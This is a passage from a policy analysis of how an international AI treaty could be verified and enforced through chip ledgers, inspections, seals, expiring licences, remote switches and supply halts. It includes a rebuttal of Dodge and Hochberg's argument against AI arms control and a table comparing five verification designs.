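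Sharing the keys among several governments would follow the advice of Baker and colleagues on joint approval, but it would help only if the treaty's drafters chose the right voting rule. With an expiring licence, the chips stop unless the licence is renewed, so requiring more signatures makes them easier to disable. If three governments hold keys and a licence needs all three signatures, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing to sign. If it needs two, two governments have to refuse. If one signature is enough, no government can abuse the switch alone, but one friendly government can keep a violator's chips running. Ansari reports that nobody has built a prototype of shared control over training runs, and that it is unclear what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond.

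Some countries might refuse to join a treaty that required a switch. A country outside the treaty has no ledger and admits no inspectors, so adding a switch could leave the parties knowing less. Such a country could also buy or make chips without the mechanism. Kellerman expects American control to encourage this, though more in some places than in others. The European Union wants to double its share of the world's chip manufacturing to 20% by 2030, but estimates suggest it will reach only 11.7%. China is pushing to replace Nvidia's chips with its own, and its refusal would damage a treaty most.

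### Stopping a violator without a switch

The host, its suppliers and the inspectorate can all respond to a violation without controlling the chips from abroad.

| Response | How soon it could work | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The host cuts the power | Minutes | The host is the violator |
| Seals, with essential parts stored elsewhere | They delay a restart by days or weeks | The host has spare parts |
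| Challenge inspection | 24 hours or more after the request | The host refuses, or the run takes only hours |
| Halt to the supply of chips | Months to years | The host makes its own chips |

When the host government orders a shutdown, inspectors can watch the operator cut the power and then seal the switchboard. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors work alongside a data centre's staff and question them. That would give inspectors a good chance of noticing an unapproved run, but if the host government had ordered the run, the operator would ignore their request to stop it.

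Under MIRI's draft, a challenge inspection could begin within 24 hours of the council's call, if nobody vetoed it. That is soon enough to interrupt a training run on 1,000 or 10,000 chips, but a site with 100,000 could finish its run before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors could still establish what had happened, which would help other governments decide how to respond.

A halt to supply is slower but harder to evade. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only a handful of factories, packaging plants and memory makers would have to stop. The violator would keep its existing chips but fall further behind every month. If it held a tenth of the world's computing capacity when deliveries stopped, and the world's capacity doubled each year, its share would fall to 5% after one year and 2.5% after two, before counting any chips that failed. The treaty could make the first step automatic by requiring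 factories to withhold deliveries from any country that was late with a report or refused an inspection. This would not require a vote, and the country could end the halt by filing the report or allowing the inspection.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) and Simon Goldstein would use pressure earlier, to get a deal. They think China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be prepared to use threats to get a mutual deal. Similar pressure could help keep a signatory compliant, but if it included withholding chips, it would also give China another reason to make its own.

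### The case against any AI arms control

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They argue that China would sign an AI treaty intending to cheat, while American courts would make the United States comply. China is behind in advanced models and chips, so slowing everyone down would also help it catch up.

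Dodge and Hochberg consider verification almost impossible because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". They also point out that after the First World War the Allies knew Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to stop it. Dodge and Hochberg would instead have the United States deny chips, chipmaking tools and cloud services to China and its allies, without asking for their cooperation. According to a note at the end of the article, Anthropic's AI model Claude largely wrote the section with the inventory argument, based on a conversation with one of the two.

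The inventory argument is correct that a ledger can't show whether chips are used for a legal brief or a phishing campaign, so a treaty that banned certain uses would need other methods. But a cap on the number of chips, or a duty to keep them off, applies to the chips themselves, which inspectors can count. Dodge and Hochberg say computing time is not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", but they don't discuss serial numbers, sampling or seals.

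Their own policy also requires tracking chips. They want controls on "the chips already in the wild", and they cite smuggling through Singapore as evidence that chips evade today's controls. The United States would have to find diverted chips in China without Chinese records or access to Chinese buildings. A treaty would provide at least some of both.

The prospect of Chinese cheating is a reason to insist on inspections. It rules out a treaty only if inspections can't work, and researchers who have studied whether they can are more hopeful. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics and still found that many agreements appear verifiable, some with existing hardware. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident in verification, but that cheaters could probably get around the technical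 methods until researchers make substantial progress. Neither group has tested a full system against a government.

Dodge and Hochberg have a stronger argument about political will. Inspectors can report a violation, but other governments have to respond, and they might choose not to, as they did in the 1930s. An expiring licence would stop the chips if governments did nothing, but officials would probably renew licences automatically to avoid disrupting business, so someone would still have to decide to stop. Whether a treaty would favour China depends on its terms. A freeze at current levels would preserve the American lead, while an equal cap on both countries would erase it.

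### Five designs compared

Each design in the table adds one feature to the design above it. The detection times assume that a host secretly removes 200 of the 20,000 chips at a site, and that inspectors visit four times a year on random dates and check 296 chips each time.

The last two features affect what happens after a removal more than how soon anyone notices it. A licence works wherever its chip is, so a host could keep requesting licences for the 200 chips and carry the licences to the hidden building on a memory stick. Outsiders would know to refuse the next licence only after inspectors or a location check had exposed the removal. A direct shutdown command would then work within minutes on chips connected to a network, but not at all on chips that the host had isolated.

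| Design | Time to detect the removal | Information disclosed | Power given to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger with inspections | A little over three months on average | Medium: sites, numbers of chips and their status | Low: they can report, request visits and withhold supplies |
| Plus seals and cameras | The next visit, about three months on average, but with less chance of missing it | Medium: also who enters the halls and when | Low: the same |
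| Plus timed location | About a day if the chips go far away, otherwise the next visit | High: also each chip's rough position between visits | Low to medium: the same, with better information for sanctions or an attack |
| Plus expiring licences | No sooner, unless a chip must pass a location check to get a licence | High: also which chips are in use and for how long | High: they can stop chips within hours or days by refusing to renew |
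| Plus remote switch | No sooner | High: the same | Very high: they can stop connected chips within minutes |
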